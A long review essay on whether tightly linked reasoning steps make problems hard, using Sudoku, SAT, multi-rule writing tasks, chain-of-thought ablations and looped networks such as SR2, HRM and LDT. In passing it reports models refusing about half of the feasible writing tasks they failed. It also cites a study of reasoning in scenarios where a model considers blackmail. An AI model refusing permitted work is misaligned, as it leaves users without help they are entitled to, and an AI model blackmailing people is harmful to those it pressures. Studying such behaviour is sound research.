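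The extra predictions seem to help because the network learns from them. When He and colleagues gave a left-to-right network the same extra positions on 36×36 Sudokus but didn't train it to predict the digits there, its results got worse. This supports Deng and colleagues' broader view that a network benefits from working out variables that it doesn't immediately write down. That view doesn't require there to be more of these variables than possible puzzles.

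A network can also succeed with a poor order if it can change its answers. Kathuria and Kumar (2026), in *Leveraging Pretrained Language Models as Energy Functions for Glauber Dynamics Text Diffusion*, trained a 7-million-parameter network to write a full draft of the Sudoku grid and then go through the cells again, replacing digits. They picked the orders at random in advance and gave the network no information about which cells were easy. It solved 42.26% of the puzzles after one round of revision and 91.82% after three, slightly more than Kim and colleagues' best result on Sudokus from the same source. Each round also gave the network more steps in sequence, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from correcting mistakes and how much from extra computation.

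Kathuria and Kumar had to hide six cells at a time during these revisions, although the network replaced only one of them at each step. When they hid a single cell, the network improved much more slowly, probably because it got stuck on grids where no single change helped. The 4×4 grid with the altered clue had the same problem, since its three repairs worked only when made together.

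## Do tighter links between steps make a problem harder?

If the hidden steps nearly determine one another, a solver can't correct them one at a time, so Deng and colleagues' dependence claim would predict grids where no single change helps. But Deng and colleagues offer the claim as a general reason why reasoning is hard, so problems with tighter links should usually be harder than problems with looser ones.

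### A row of equal digits

A puzzle could consist of a row of 100 cells in which the first contains a 7 and each later cell must repeat the digit before it. By Deng and colleagues' formula, these cells depend on one another as strongly as possible, because any 99 of them determine the remaining one. Changing the first digit would change all the others, whereas changing a clue in the 4×4 Sudoku altered only three of the nine blanks. Yet the solver only has to write 7 in every cell, which a transformer can do in a single layer because every position can attend directly to the first cell.

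The formula therefore can't separate easy problems from hard ones. It gives a string with an even number of 1s the same score as the row of 7s. Counting the forced changes would rank the row as harder, because it needs 99 and the string needs only one, but parity is the task that networks struggle to learn.

Deng and colleagues could answer that they meant more densely connected problems than the row of 7s. They describe the latent variables as "densely structured", and the row is sparse, since each cell shares a rule with at most two others. To test the claim for dense problems, we need a way to measure how a problem's rules connect its variables.

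### Drawing the rules as a graph

The usual method is to draw a constraint graph, with one point for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a rule. The row of equal digits becomes a path with 99 lines. In a 9×9 Sudoku, every cell shares a row, column or box with 20 others, so the graph has 810 lines.

Computer scientists often describe such a graph by its treewidth, which measures how hard it is to break the problem into small parts. A solver removes the variables one at a time. Before removing a variable, the solver lists the combinations of its neighbours' values that leave that variable at least one legal value. It then draws lines between those neighbours, because the list now links them. The treewidth is the largest number of neighbours any variable has when the solver removes it, using the order that keeps this number as small as possible.

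Suppose Ann, Ben, Cat and Dan sit around a table, each must have fish or pasta, and nobody may have the same meal as the person beside them. Ann's neighbours are Ben and Dan, so she has a legal meal only if those two have the same one. The solver records that condition as a line between Ben and Dan, then removes Ann. Ben's neighbours are now Cat and Dan. He must match Dan and differ from Cat, which is possible only if Cat and Dan differ. The solver records this and removes Ben, leaving only Cat and Dan, whose meals are easy to choose. Nobody had more than two neighbours when removed, and no other order does better, so the treewidth is two.

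If each variable can take d values and the treewidth is w, no list needs more than d^w entries. For a fixed treewidth, the work grows only in proportion to the number of variables. The row of equal digits has a treewidth of one. In an empty 9×9 Sudoku, the first cell removed has 20 neighbours, so its list would need about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ entries.

Clues shrink the graph because a solver no longer has to consider cells that already contain a digit. An empty 4×4 grid has 16 cells, 56 lines and a treewidth of at least seven. The seven clues in the earlier example leave nine blanks, 18 lines and a treewidth of three, so no list needs more than 64 entries.

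Problems with a small treewidth are guaranteed to be manageable, but some with a large treewidth are easy too. If we rewrite the rule for the row of 7s as "every cell must equal every other cell", the graph gains a line between every pair of cells and its treewidth rises from 1 to 99. The solution is the same and copying still works, so density alone isn't enough to support the dependence claim.

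### How many rounds a Sudoku takes

Some 9×9 Sudokus are harder than others, even though they all have the same rules and, in every finished grid, the other cells determine each digit. The tightness of those links therefore can't explain the difference in difficulty. Some of it comes from chain depth, which is the number of rounds a puzzle needs when a solver fills in all the forced cells at once in each round.

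Salvatori and Forasassi (2026), in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, sorted 18,000 test puzzles by chain depth. Their reference solver fills every naked and hidden single in each round. If it finds none, it copies one digit from the solution, which also counts as a round. The median puzzle took seven rounds, and about 14% took 15 or more.

The table gives the percentage of puzzles that each of two looped networks solved. The larger network, with 1.1 million parameters, works on each puzzle in one long series of updates. The smaller one, with 105,000 parameters, works in stages and receives its previous answer at the start of each stage.

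| Network | All puzzles, one attempt | 15 or more rounds, one attempt | All puzzles, 1,024 attempts | 15 or more rounds, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, one long series | 68.2 | 18 | 97.2 | 87 |
| Smaller, in stages | 85.7 | 45 | 99.3 | 95 |

Both networks did much worse on deep puzzles. The larger one also needed more updates to solve them. The rank correlation between updates and chain depth was 0.85, where 1 would mean that deeper puzzles always took more updates. Salvatori and Forasassi compare this to carrying out the deductions one after another. The correlation was only 0.32 for the smaller network, which solved 80% of the puzzles in its first stage.

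The extra attempts suggest that depth was not a hard limit. For each attempt, the researchers relabelled the puzzle's digits, so that every 3 might become a 7, and then kept the network's most confident answer across attempts. Relabelling changes neither the chain depth nor the links between cells, yet the larger network's accuracy on the deepest puzzles rose from 18% to 87%. In most of the puzzles it had failed without the extra attempts, the network could evidently carry out a chain of that length, but not reliably.

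Deep puzzles may differ in other ways too. They probably tend to have fewer clues. Naked and hidden singles alone were not enough to finish 11.5% of the test set. The reference solver copied a correct digit whenever it got stuck, so it skipped the backtracking that some of these puzzles would otherwise require.

Extra clues also count against the idea that tighter links make a problem harder. An extra correct clue fixes more of the grid from the start, but it can never make propagation take longer, because every cell that was forced before is still forced. If the 4 at the end of row 1 were an eighth clue in the 4×4 puzzle, the chain depth would fall from three to two.

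### The hardest 3-SAT puzzles are in the middle

Researchers can tighten the links between steps in a 3-SAT puzzle by adding clauses. Each clause rules out one of the eight ways to set its three variables. With 10 variables there are 1,024 possible assignments, and an average of 269 satisfy 10 random clauses. The average falls to about three with 43 clauses and to 0.0004 with 110, so almost none of the 110-clause puzzles has a solution.

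Adding clauses tightens a puzzle, but it makes the puzzle harder for conventional solvers only up to about 4.27 clauses per variable. Beyond that, difficulty falls. In large random puzzles, this is also the point at which nearly all of them stop having a solution. With far fewer clauses, there are so many solutions that most guesses lead to one. With far more, a wrong guess soon causes a contradiction, so the solver can quickly rule out whole groups of assignments. Near the peak, a wrong guess may look fine for a long time. Wolf and colleagues' theory of search also predicts that mistakes discovered late add the most work.

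Hazra and colleagues tested language models on about 5,000 formulas with up to 10 variables and 1 to 11 clauses per variable. The models had to find a working assignment or report that there was none. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 did well at both ends of the range, but their accuracy dropped to about 10% near the peak. DeepSeek R1, the one model in the main comparison trained to reason at length, did better near the peak than the others did on the easy formulas.

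The other models also did better when a larger share of the possible assignments satisfied all the clauses, but this made little difference to R1. Hazra and colleagues suspect that some of the success at the easy ends came from pattern matching. A model could learn, for example, that a very long list of clauses usually has no solution.

R1's mistakes near the peak give the dependence claim some support. In one printed example, it undid a guess but kept treating a value that followed from that guess as settled. When variables are tightly linked, a solver has to withdraw every consequence of a bad guess, and R1 missed one. It also overlooked clauses and sometimes stopped before finishing its search, but those are failures of thoroughness.

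A study of larger puzzles didn't find the same peak. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) gave 12 models formulas with 75 variables and between 3.5 and 5.5 clauses per variable. Most models answered "satisfiable" almost every time, so their accuracy was nearly perfect at 3.5 clauses per variable, where almost every formula has a solution, and close to zero at 5 and above, where almost none does. GPT-5 and o1 did better, but neither reproduced the conventional solver's pattern.

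The two studies disagree about formulas with many clauses, which were easy for the models Hazra and colleagues tested. The studies used different prompts and formula sizes, so we can't tell which difference caused the disagreement. At 75 variables, though, most models seem to have been guessing, in which case their accuracy mainly reflects how often they guessed correctly.

Zhang and colleagues tested models on pairs of formulas to reduce the benefit of guessing. Each pair contained a formula with no solution and a copy made solvable by one small edit, such as flipping a literal or deleting a clause. A model scored a point only if it got both formulas right, so always answering "satisfiable" would score zero and tossing a coin would score about 0.25. GPT-5 scored 0.79 on formulas with 25 variables and 0.35 on those with 50, although only about 20% of the 50-variable runs finished before timing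 out. Models without reasoning training typically scored below 0.2 by 25 variables.

All the unsolvable formulas in these pairs had between 3.5 and 4 clauses per variable, so each variable appeared in about 11 clauses whatever the size of the puzzle. The models did far worse on puzzles with 50 variables than on those with 10, even though the typical variable was no more tightly constrained. The formula for dependence doesn't capture this effect of size. Newer models have replaced all those in both studies, so the scores are more useful for comparing puzzles than for judging what models can do now.

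The comparison with 2-SAT, where each clause has only two literals, is even harder to reconcile with the dependence claim. Links in 2-SAT are tighter in one respect, because if one literal in a clause is false, the other must be true, whereas a 3-SAT clause with one false literal still leaves a choice.

Tight links between steps make 2-SAT easier. Suppose a solver guesses that A is true and follows every forced consequence. If it finds a contradiction, A must be false. If it doesn't, every clause that mentions a variable it has set now contains a true literal, and the remaining clauses are unchanged. The guess is therefore safe, and the solver never has to revisit it. In 3-SAT, a guess can leave behind shortened clauses that cause a contradiction much later.

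The models' results fit this. GPT-5 kept a high pair score on 2-SAT up to 50 variables, the largest size tested, and R1 was almost perfect in Hazra and colleagues' 2-SAT tests. The two formulas in each of Zhang and colleagues' 2-SAT pairs differed by a single edit, as in the 3-SAT pairs, so the answer's sensitivity to small changes can't explain why 3-SAT was so much harder.

### Twelve writing rules at once

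Tasks whose rules have little to do with one another are at the other extreme. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked 15 models to write short texts that obeyed between 1 and 12 rules. For example, a text about renewable energy might have to avoid the letter "e", contain exactly three paragraphs and include the word "solar". There were 36 kinds of rule, and a program checked whether the text obeyed each one.

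If the failures are independent, the chances of obeying each rule multiply, as they do for the steps of a long task. A model that obeys each of eight rules 90% of the time would then obey all eight only 43% of the time. Success rates fell sharply as rules were added. GPT-5.5, the best model, fell below 50% at seven rules and Claude 4.7 Opus at six, while 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

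Vasileva compared 601 pairs of rules to see whether failing one went with failing the other. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two always fail together, the average was 0.067. The few strong links had a simple cause. For example, two rules that both depend on the sentence count tend to fail together when the model writes the wrong number of sentences.

Success on each separate rule also fell steadily as the number of rules, k, grew, along a curve that Vasileva fitted to the results for one to eight rules:

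```
average success on each rule = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)
```

The curve predicted the average for 9 to 12 rules to within 0.2 percentage points, but it describes individual models less well. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed their own versions of the curve, but the scores of ten of the 15 models levelled off above the prediction at 12 rules. Rules such as avoiding a particular word helped these models, because such rules stay easy however many others there are.

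This curve shows that the rules were not completely independent. If they were, adding a rule would not change a model's success on the others, but the average success rate fell from about 72% with one rule to 41% with eight. More rules seem to make every rule harder to keep track of, even without any particular pair interfering. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also refused to answer about half of the possible tasks they failed, and a refusal is likely to break several rules at once.

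These results confirm that an all-or-nothing score can collapse even when the parts of a task are only loosely linked. But they can't show that tight links are harmless, because Vasileva's program discarded any combination whose rules conflicted. At 12 rules, it rejected about 98% of the combinations it tried.

Asking a model to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Planning should help if the difficulty is fitting rules together, so this result also suggests that the models mainly failed to carry out individual instructions.

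### Changing one step in the working

Links within a problem differ from links within a model's written reasoning. Suppose a model working on the 4×4 Sudoku writes that row 1 ends in 4, and a researcher deletes that sentence. The model can work out the 4 again from the clues, so the final answer doesn't depend on that sentence, even though the digit is still tightly linked to the rest of the grid.

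Tight links mean that a wrong guess forces several changes, but they can also make reasoning easier to repair. A solver who has the rest of the grid can use the links to restore a deleted digit or notice a wrong one.

Experiments on written reasoning show that much more depends on some steps than on others. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The solutions averaged 144 sentences each. For each sentence, they had the model continue from that point 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times without it. They then compared the final answers, counting a continuation without the sentence only if the model had replaced it with something different in meaning.

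Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the largest effects. Calculations mattered less, often because an earlier decision had already determined them. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because each 6 becomes four binary digits (0110) but the first one loses its leading zero. The model initially headed towards 20. The turning point was a sentence in which it decided to convert the number to decimal first. The arithmetic that followed was long but fairly predictable.

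This pattern only partly matches the claim that changing one step forces changes in many others, because a few steps redirect everything after them but many do not. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) similarly reports that when researchers deleted or altered an important step, the model could still recover the right answer from other steps that repeated the information.

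Some reasoning steps come too late to affect the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often settle on an answer suddenly, well before they stop reasoning, and that the steps after this point don't change the answer's probability. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

Deleting a sentence once may also underestimate its importance, because the model can write the same idea again later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore regenerated the text until the idea stayed out. In scenarios where a model had to decide whether to blackmail someone, statements of a plan were hard to remove, but removing them had large effects. Sentences that the researchers wrote and inserted into the reasoning had much smaller effects than replacements the model generated.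 These decisions had no logically correct answer, so the effect sizes may not carry over to puzzles.

The links researchers measure inside a model may not match the logical links in the text. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to each sentence in turn and measured how much this changed its predictions for each later sentence. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compared measurements of this kind with the logical links in written solutions to competition problems. The measurements were little better at identifying those links than picking the nearest earlier sentences.

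A simpler task lets researchers compare how steps depend on one another in the problem with how they depend on one another in the model's reasoning. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave models invented facts of the form "the r of X is Y" and questions that required following two to six of them in order. The models wrote down the result of each lookup. The researchers then changed one written result to another name and checked whether the final answer changed to the one that followed from the new name. With Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, the answer changed this way 88.2% of the time.

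They also kept the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activity at that step with activity from a run in which the step had a different result. The answer changed as predicted in 76.9% of these tests, compared with 11.3% when they made the replacement at a random position. The rate was about the same for short and long chains in Qwen3-4B, but in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B it fell from 68.4% for chains of two lookups to 29.7% for chains of six. Both models faced the same kinds of problem with the same links between steps, so the difference came from how much each model used what it had written.

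## Small networks that revise their answer repeatedly: evidence from Sudoku and mazes

Deng and colleagues reasoned that when a puzzle has many tightly linked hidden steps, a network should keep revising one internal state until its parts are consistent. They built a looped network called SR2 to do this, and other researchers have built many similar ones. Most of these networks are trained on Sudoku-Extreme, which has 1,000 training and 422,786 test Sudokus that need 22 backtracking steps on average. Several are also trained on Maze-Hard, which has 1,000 training and 1,000 test mazes on a 30×30 grid. The task in each maze is to mark a shortest path from start to goal.

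### SR2, step by step

SR2 has a single transformer layer, f, which it applies 256 times to an internal state, z. The state holds a list of numbers for each cell, and all of them start at zero. With x as the puzzle, the updates are:

```
updates 1 to 16:      z = f(z, x)
updates 17 to 256:    z = f(z, 0)
```

The network combines its state with the puzzle in each of the first 16 updates. In the remaining 240, it receives a blank input and works only from its state. Deng and colleagues expected this to stop the network from relying on superficial patterns in the clues.

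Training through hundreds of updates is difficult because the correction signal fades as it passes back through them. SR2 therefore reads a complete answer out of z after every 16 updates. The training procedure compares this answer with the solution, adjusts the weights, and starts the next 16 updates from the same z. Corrections never pass back into earlier groups of updates.

The table gives the percentage of test puzzles that each network solved. HRM, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, is a looped network from 2025 that updates one of its two internal states more often than the other.

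| Network | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 27.3 million | 1.17 | 0 |
| One looped layer | 3.4 million | 0 | 30.4 |
| One looped layer, puzzle added at every update | 3.4 million | 42.52 | 48.4 |
| Eight looped layers, puzzle added and answers checked at intervals | 27.3 million | 53.12 | 70.8 |
| HRM | 27.3 million | 55.0 | 74.5 |
| SR2 | 3.4 million | 66.63 | 93.7 |

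SR2 also did slightly better than HRM on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. It solved 44.3% of the first version, compared with 40.3% for HRM, and 6.7% of the second, compared with 5.0% for HRM.

Deng and colleagues trained all of these small networks from scratch, each on one kind of puzzle, and did not test any language models. The results can show that SR2's design suits Sudoku and mazes, but not that the argument correctly explains why language models fail.

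The most informative ablation (a test that removes or changes one part of a design) gave the network the puzzle at all 256 updates. It solved 53.11% of the Sudokus, 13.5 points fewer than SR2. The network solved 63.32% when it received the puzzle during two of the 16 intervals, and 55.25% when it received it during four. Less access to the clues helped, as Deng and colleagues had predicted, but accuracy fell to zero when they stopped repeating the puzzle during the first interval. Training separate layers for the two stages, instead of one shared layer, lowered SR2's accuracy to 59.76%.

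These ablations test the design but not the two hypotheses behind it, because every version was run on the same puzzles, with the same number of hidden steps and the same links between them. Deng and colleagues came closer to varying the task when they tried SR2 on photographs of birds. It identified under 45% of them, compared with roughly 75% for a standard vision transformer, and they concluded that revision helps only when the hidden structure is complicated. The result fits their argument, but it could equally be explained by bird recognition taking few steps in sequence.

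### A convergence proof that proves too much

Deng and colleagues' proof that SR2's updates converge assumes that f is a contraction, which brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor L, less than 1, at every update:

```
‖f(z1, x) − f(z2, x)‖ ≤ L · ‖z1 − z2‖
```

They assume the same when the input is blank. A standard theorem then guarantees that each kind of update has exactly one fixed point, and that repeating the update converges to it from any starting state.

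The mathematics is correct, but it implies that SR2 would give practically the same answer to every puzzle, so it could not solve as many as two-thirds of the test set. The last 240 updates receive the same blank input for every puzzle, so their fixed point is also the same. Two Sudokus might leave z in very different states after the first 16 updates, but every later update shrinks the difference. With L = 0.9, 240 updates shrink it to about 10⁻¹¹ of its original size.

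The trained network must therefore break the assumption or barely satisfy it. If each update shrank differences by only 0.1%, about 79% of the difference between two puzzles would survive all 240 updates. But the network would then stop far from its fixed point, so the theorem would be no use for understanding its answers.

SR2's published pseudocode adds the puzzle only in the first of the 16 intervals, and the description of the ablations treats any later repetition as a change to the default. However, the paper also recommends "a single reflection per alignment", which could mean adding the puzzle once per interval. In that case the objection would disappear, because each puzzle would have its own resting state, so the answer could depend on the puzzle even under the contraction assumption. But the theorem would have to be restated, because it describes one long run of updates without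 the puzzle.

### Settling on the wrong grid

If each update were a contraction, the network would have only one fixed point for each puzzle, even with the puzzle present at every update, so the starting state could not affect where the network ends up. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, followed HRM's internal state through individual Sudokus and found that it behaves quite differently.

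On a single puzzle, HRM's error usually drops quickly, stays level for a long time, and then either drops abruptly to zero or never reaches it. Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly as HRM repeats its updates, which makes the process look like gradual refinement. In some failures, the state settles at a fixed point that gives a wrong grid. Ren and Liu mapped two competing fixed points for one puzzle, one right and one wrong. States that started near the right one reached it in one or two rounds, while those that started near the wrong one stayed there for many rounds or permanently.

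This pattern supports part of the claim that intermediate steps depend on one another. Ren and Liu counted the repeated digits in each row, column and box of the grids the network would produce between the two fixed points. The count rose slightly on the way from the wrong grid to the right one before dropping to zero.

The 4×4 puzzle with the altered clue behaves the same way. If the solver changes the clue but keeps the old digits everywhere else, the count of repeats is 3. Correcting the bottom cell of column 2 lowers it to 2. Making just one of the two remaining repairs raises it back to 3, and only making both brings it to 0. A network that always reduced the number of repeats at each step would get stuck after the first correction.

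HRM also failed on puzzles without difficult links. It sometimes got a Sudoku wrong when only one cell was blank, although the other 80 digits determine the missing one. On grids with one blank row, it could find the right answer in the first two rounds and then change it to a wrong one. On very simple puzzles like these, it kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time.

Ren and Liu attribute these failures to HRM's training, which used only very hard puzzles and required the complete solution after every round, so the model was rarely trained on nearly finished grids. When they added a partly completed copy of each training puzzle, the failures disappeared and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

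Ren and Liu then raised HRM's accuracy to 96.9% without changing the architecture. They ran each test puzzle in several versions with relabelled digits, used ten copies of the network saved at different points in training, and took a vote among the runs that stopped by themselves. Relabelling alone had raised the original network's accuracy to 73.2%. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses instead of reasoning. Conventional Sudoku solvers also guess, but HRM seems to lack a reliable way to detect a bad guess and abandon it.

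### Is looping what matters?

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) compared HRM with four simpler networks on Sudoku-Extreme. The networks that revised an internal state got more cells right with each of 16 rounds. A plain transformer still had more than 30 wrong cells per grid, as did a recurrent network that read the grid in order without revising its answer. A looped transformer with one state solved slightly more puzzles than HRM, so HRM's success doesn't seem to come from having two states that update at different speeds. Deng and colleagues' eight-layer looped network, which came within two points of HRM, also suggests this.

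Looping alone is not enough, however. In *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, Sapunov (2026) trained a network that applies one transformer layer up to 18 times and learns when to stop. Besides a position for each of the 81 Sudoku cells, the network has extra positions, called memory tokens, that can hold intermediate results. The table shows the results of three training runs for each number of memory tokens.

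| Memory tokens | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% on average |
| 4 | about 56% in two runs, 5.4% in the third |
| 8 | 57.4% on average |
| 16 | 56.9% on average |
| 32 | 56.4% on average |
| 64 | about 56% in two runs, 4.5% in the third |

With a small penalty for extra rounds, the network also averaged fewer rounds when it had more memory tokens, dropping from 11.6 with eight tokens to 8.3 with 64. This supports the general idea that a network needs room for latent variables. But eight tokens were enough for an 81-cell grid, and Sapunov notes that the need for memory tokens is specific to this architecture, because HRM solves Sudokus without any.

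The starting weights mattered just as much. With the usual starting weights, the network at first stopped after about two rounds. In most runs it never learned to continue long enough, and only 4 of 13 runs succeeded. Sapunov fixed this by setting the weights so that the network used nearly all its rounds at first and then learned to stop sooner. The puzzles and their hidden steps had not changed, so the failures came from training.

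Sapunov's results also suggest caution about SR2's ablations. With the network fixed at 18 rounds, three runs that differed only in random seed solved 44.9%, 52.0% and 63.4% of the puzzles. Deng and colleagues give a single accuracy for each version of SR2, and most differences between them are smaller than this spread.

Training set size also made a large difference. Sapunov's main networks trained on 3.8 million puzzles. When trained on only 1,000, the number Deng and colleagues used in their tests, the network memorised them and solved 6% to 8% of new puzzles.

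### What the hidden state contains

SR2's results don't show which variables its state holds. Rodrigues and Kang looked for such variables in HRM and found that simple classifiers could detect facts from its state, such as whether a row contained a repeated digit, with about 90% accuracy. But removing the directions these classifiers used did no more damage than removing random ones. HRM's state contains this information, but there is no sign that the network uses it in that form.

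HRM's slower state carries the solution to a particular puzzle. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced it with the state from another Sudoku, the answer shifted towards the other puzzle's solution. Giving an early round the state from a later one slightly improved accuracy, so later rounds were using the results of earlier ones. In mazes, by contrast, most of the path was settled after the first update.

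The workings of the transformer that Kniazev and Fijalkow trained on written Sudoku solutions are much clearer, because it relied on its record of the digits in each row, column and box. Its record of single cells was less clear, and classifiers identified the digit in a given cell only about 80% of the time. In some middle layers, certain attention heads, which move information between positions, concentrated on particular rows, columns or boxes and lowered the scores of digits already present there. In the last layer, individual neurons responded when a specific cell had only one possible digit left.

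This way of storing the puzzle takes advantage of the links between cells. Listing the possible digits for all 81 cells takes 729 yes-or-no facts, but the network could derive them from just 243, one for each digit in each row, column and box. Dependence made the hidden variables more compact here, so large size and tight links do not always add to each other's difficulty.

Kniazev and Fijalkow's network, which has no looped state, solved 97.5% of its test grids by writing out its steps, including guesses and dead ends. This figure isn't comparable with the Sudoku-Extreme scores because the puzzles came from a different collection. The network also trained on 2.7 million puzzles with every solution step shown, whereas SR2 trained on 1,000 puzzles with only the finished grids.

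### One run or many

By late 2026, several small networks had solved nearly all the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models* (Hoover, Blayney and Whittington, 2026) compared seven looped networks on the same test set. For five of them, it also measured how many puzzles the network solved in a single run that could end when the network's own stopping criterion was met.

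| Network | Parameters | Solved in one run | Solved with the full method | What the full method adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27.0 million | 54.7% | 54.6% | No extra runs |
| Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) | 5.0 million | 83.8% | 85.7% | No extra runs |
| Equilibrium Reasoners (EqR) | 5.0 million | 86.1% | 99.5% | 128 restarts with random noise |
| Tiny Recursive Message Passing (TRMP) | 33,000 | 93.8% | 99.9% | The most confident of 64 noisy runs |
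| Energy-Based Reasoners (EBR) | 1.8 million | 99.3% | 99.9% | The best of up to five runs |
| Generative Recursive Reasoning (GRAM) | 9.1 million | – | 96.1% | A vote among 20 runs |
| Flow Reasoning Models (FRM) | 7.0 million | – | 99.1% | No extra runs |

With extra attempts, EqR and TRMP solved most of the puzzles they had missed in a single run, which matches what Ren and Liu found with HRM. EBR and FRM are better evidence for repeated revision because they reached about 99% without relying on many restarts. EBR learns to give its hidden state a score, called an energy, and changes the state to lower that score, with some random noise. This resembles Deng and colleagues' description of a state gradually becoming consistent. These networks were given the same puzzles as SR2, so the 33-point gap between SR2 and EBR must come from how the networks work and learn.

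Tasks with several right answers are harder for a network that always gives the same one. Hoover and colleagues also report results on a puzzle in which the solver adds queens to a partly filled chessboard so that no two attack each other. The training data pair each unfinished board with each of its valid completions. TRM, which has no randomness, solved 67.4% of the 8×8 boards and 17.5% of the 10×10 ones. GRAM, which can sample different solutions, solved 99.4% and 88.9% in a single attempt. The difficulty here does seem to come from a large number of possibilities, but these were different valid answers rather than different routes to one answer.

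### Keeping a list of possible digits

The Lattice Deduction Transformer (LDT), introduced in *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026), uses lists like those in the first 4×4 example as its internal state. For every cell, it records which of the nine digits are still possible. A looped transformer takes these lists as input and removes any digit it rates very unlikely. If the lists still leave a choice, the program picks a random cell and keeps only its most likely digit. When a separate output of the network signals a contradiction, the search starts again from the original puzzle.

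LDT, which has 800,000 parameters and was trained on 1,000 puzzles, solved 99.988% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles within 1,000 rounds of search and 99.999% within 10,000. It gave four wrong answers in 1.27 million attempts with the 1,000-round limit, and in its other failures it gave no answer.

LDT fits Deng and colleagues' argument in some ways, since it keeps explicit hidden variables and revises them many times. But it depends heavily on search. After one round with 64 parallel searches, 75% of the puzzles remained unsolved. Longer training reduced guessing, which cut the typical number of passes through the network from 1,142 to 162.

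Search, in turn, depended on noticing mistakes. In shorter training runs, a version without the output that detects contradictions solved only 26.6% of the puzzles and gave a wrong grid for all the others. Starting again after a contradiction solved 99.9%, but going back only to the latest guess solved 79.5%, partly because the search could then repeat the same bad guess. Wolf and colleagues' theory, in which failed attempts help only if the solver can find its early mistakes, predicts both results.

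Davis and colleagues also varied the number of times that the transformer applied its four layers before removing digits.

| Network inside LDT | Parameters | Training computation | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, applied once | 0.8 million | 0.06 | 47.9% |
| 4 layers, applied twice | 0.8 million | 0.13 | 93.4% |
| 4 layers, applied 4 times | 0.8 million | 0.25 | 99.7% |
| 4 layers, applied 16 times | 0.8 million | 1 | 99.9% |
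| 4 layers, applied once, longer training | 0.8 million | 1 | 89.1% |
| 4 wider layers, applied once | 3.2 million | 0.95 | 61.5% |
| 16 layers, applied once | 3.2 million | 1 | 99.7% |

The third column gives computation relative to 16 applications. With about the same computation, 16 separate layers did almost as well as four looped ones, while four wider layers with as many parameters as the 16-layer network did far worse. The number of steps in sequence mattered more than whether those steps reused the same weights. This strongly supports the rival explanation based on depth and qualifies Rodrigues and Kang's finding that recurrence is necessary. But the looped network needed only a quarter of the 16-layer network's parameters and gave no wrong answers in these tests, while the 16-layer network gave 17.

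LDT's learned deductions don't always carry over to larger puzzles. Davis and colleagues trained it on a version of Sudoku made of four to six joined hexagons, then tested it on puzzles with seven to ten hexagons and the same rules. It solved 77.2% of the larger puzzles and gave wrong answers to 15.8%.

Knowledge of Sudoku's symmetries, such as relabelling the digits or turning the grid, also helps these networks. Deng and colleagues used these symmetries to make 1,000 variants of each training puzzle. Without symmetries in training or testing, LDT memorised the 1,000 training puzzles and solved only 31.6% of the test set. With 3.8 million training puzzles, it solved 99.994% without using symmetries in training. A few hand-picked symmetries can therefore replace a lot of data, but a network given them learns less of the puzzle's structure for itself.

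On Maze-Hard, LDT solved 99.8% of mazes when its training included up to 512 shortest paths for each maze and 99.0% when it included one. A single maze can have millions of shortest paths. Davis and colleagues counted any of them as correct, whereas the usual rule counts only the path stored with the maze. Their best HRM network scored 84.6% under their rule and 16.7% under the usual one. Maze scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

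### Learning the rules in 42 milliseconds

Hoover and colleagues' own solver, CRAM, is much simpler than any of these networks. Its state is a full grid of guessed digits. For every pair of cells, it learns a table of costs for each combination of two digits, and it adds these up, together with a cost for each cell's own digit:

```
total cost = sum over pairs of cells of K_ij(digit in i, digit in j)
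           + sum over cells of B_i(digit in i)
```

To solve a puzzle, CRAM keeps the clues fixed, fills the blanks at random and changes one cell at a time, usually in ways that lower the total. It sometimes accepts a change that raises the total, so it can move on from grids where no single change would lower it. It runs four such searches and stops when one reaches a total as low as a solved grid's.

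CRAM solved 99.996% of Sudoku-Extreme after 42 milliseconds of training on one graphics processor. It never gave a wrong answer, but it ran out of time in 51 of about 1.2 million searches. CRAM was not given information about which cells share a row, column or box, but in every training run it learned to penalise equal digits in exactly the 810 pairs of cells that do. It needed 30 different training puzzles to solve 98% of a test sample, while EBR needed 700.

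CRAM is trained to predict each digit in a finished Sudoku grid from all the others. In Deng and colleagues' notation, it learns the distribution *p(z_i | z_-i, S(z) = 1)*, which they expect to be highly concentrated. In Sudoku it is as concentrated as possible, because the other digits leave only one choice for each cell, and this makes the rules easy to learn. Solving a new puzzle is harder because the surrounding digits are then guesses that may be wrong. CRAM's search took about 22 times as much computation on the hardest puzzles as on the easiest.

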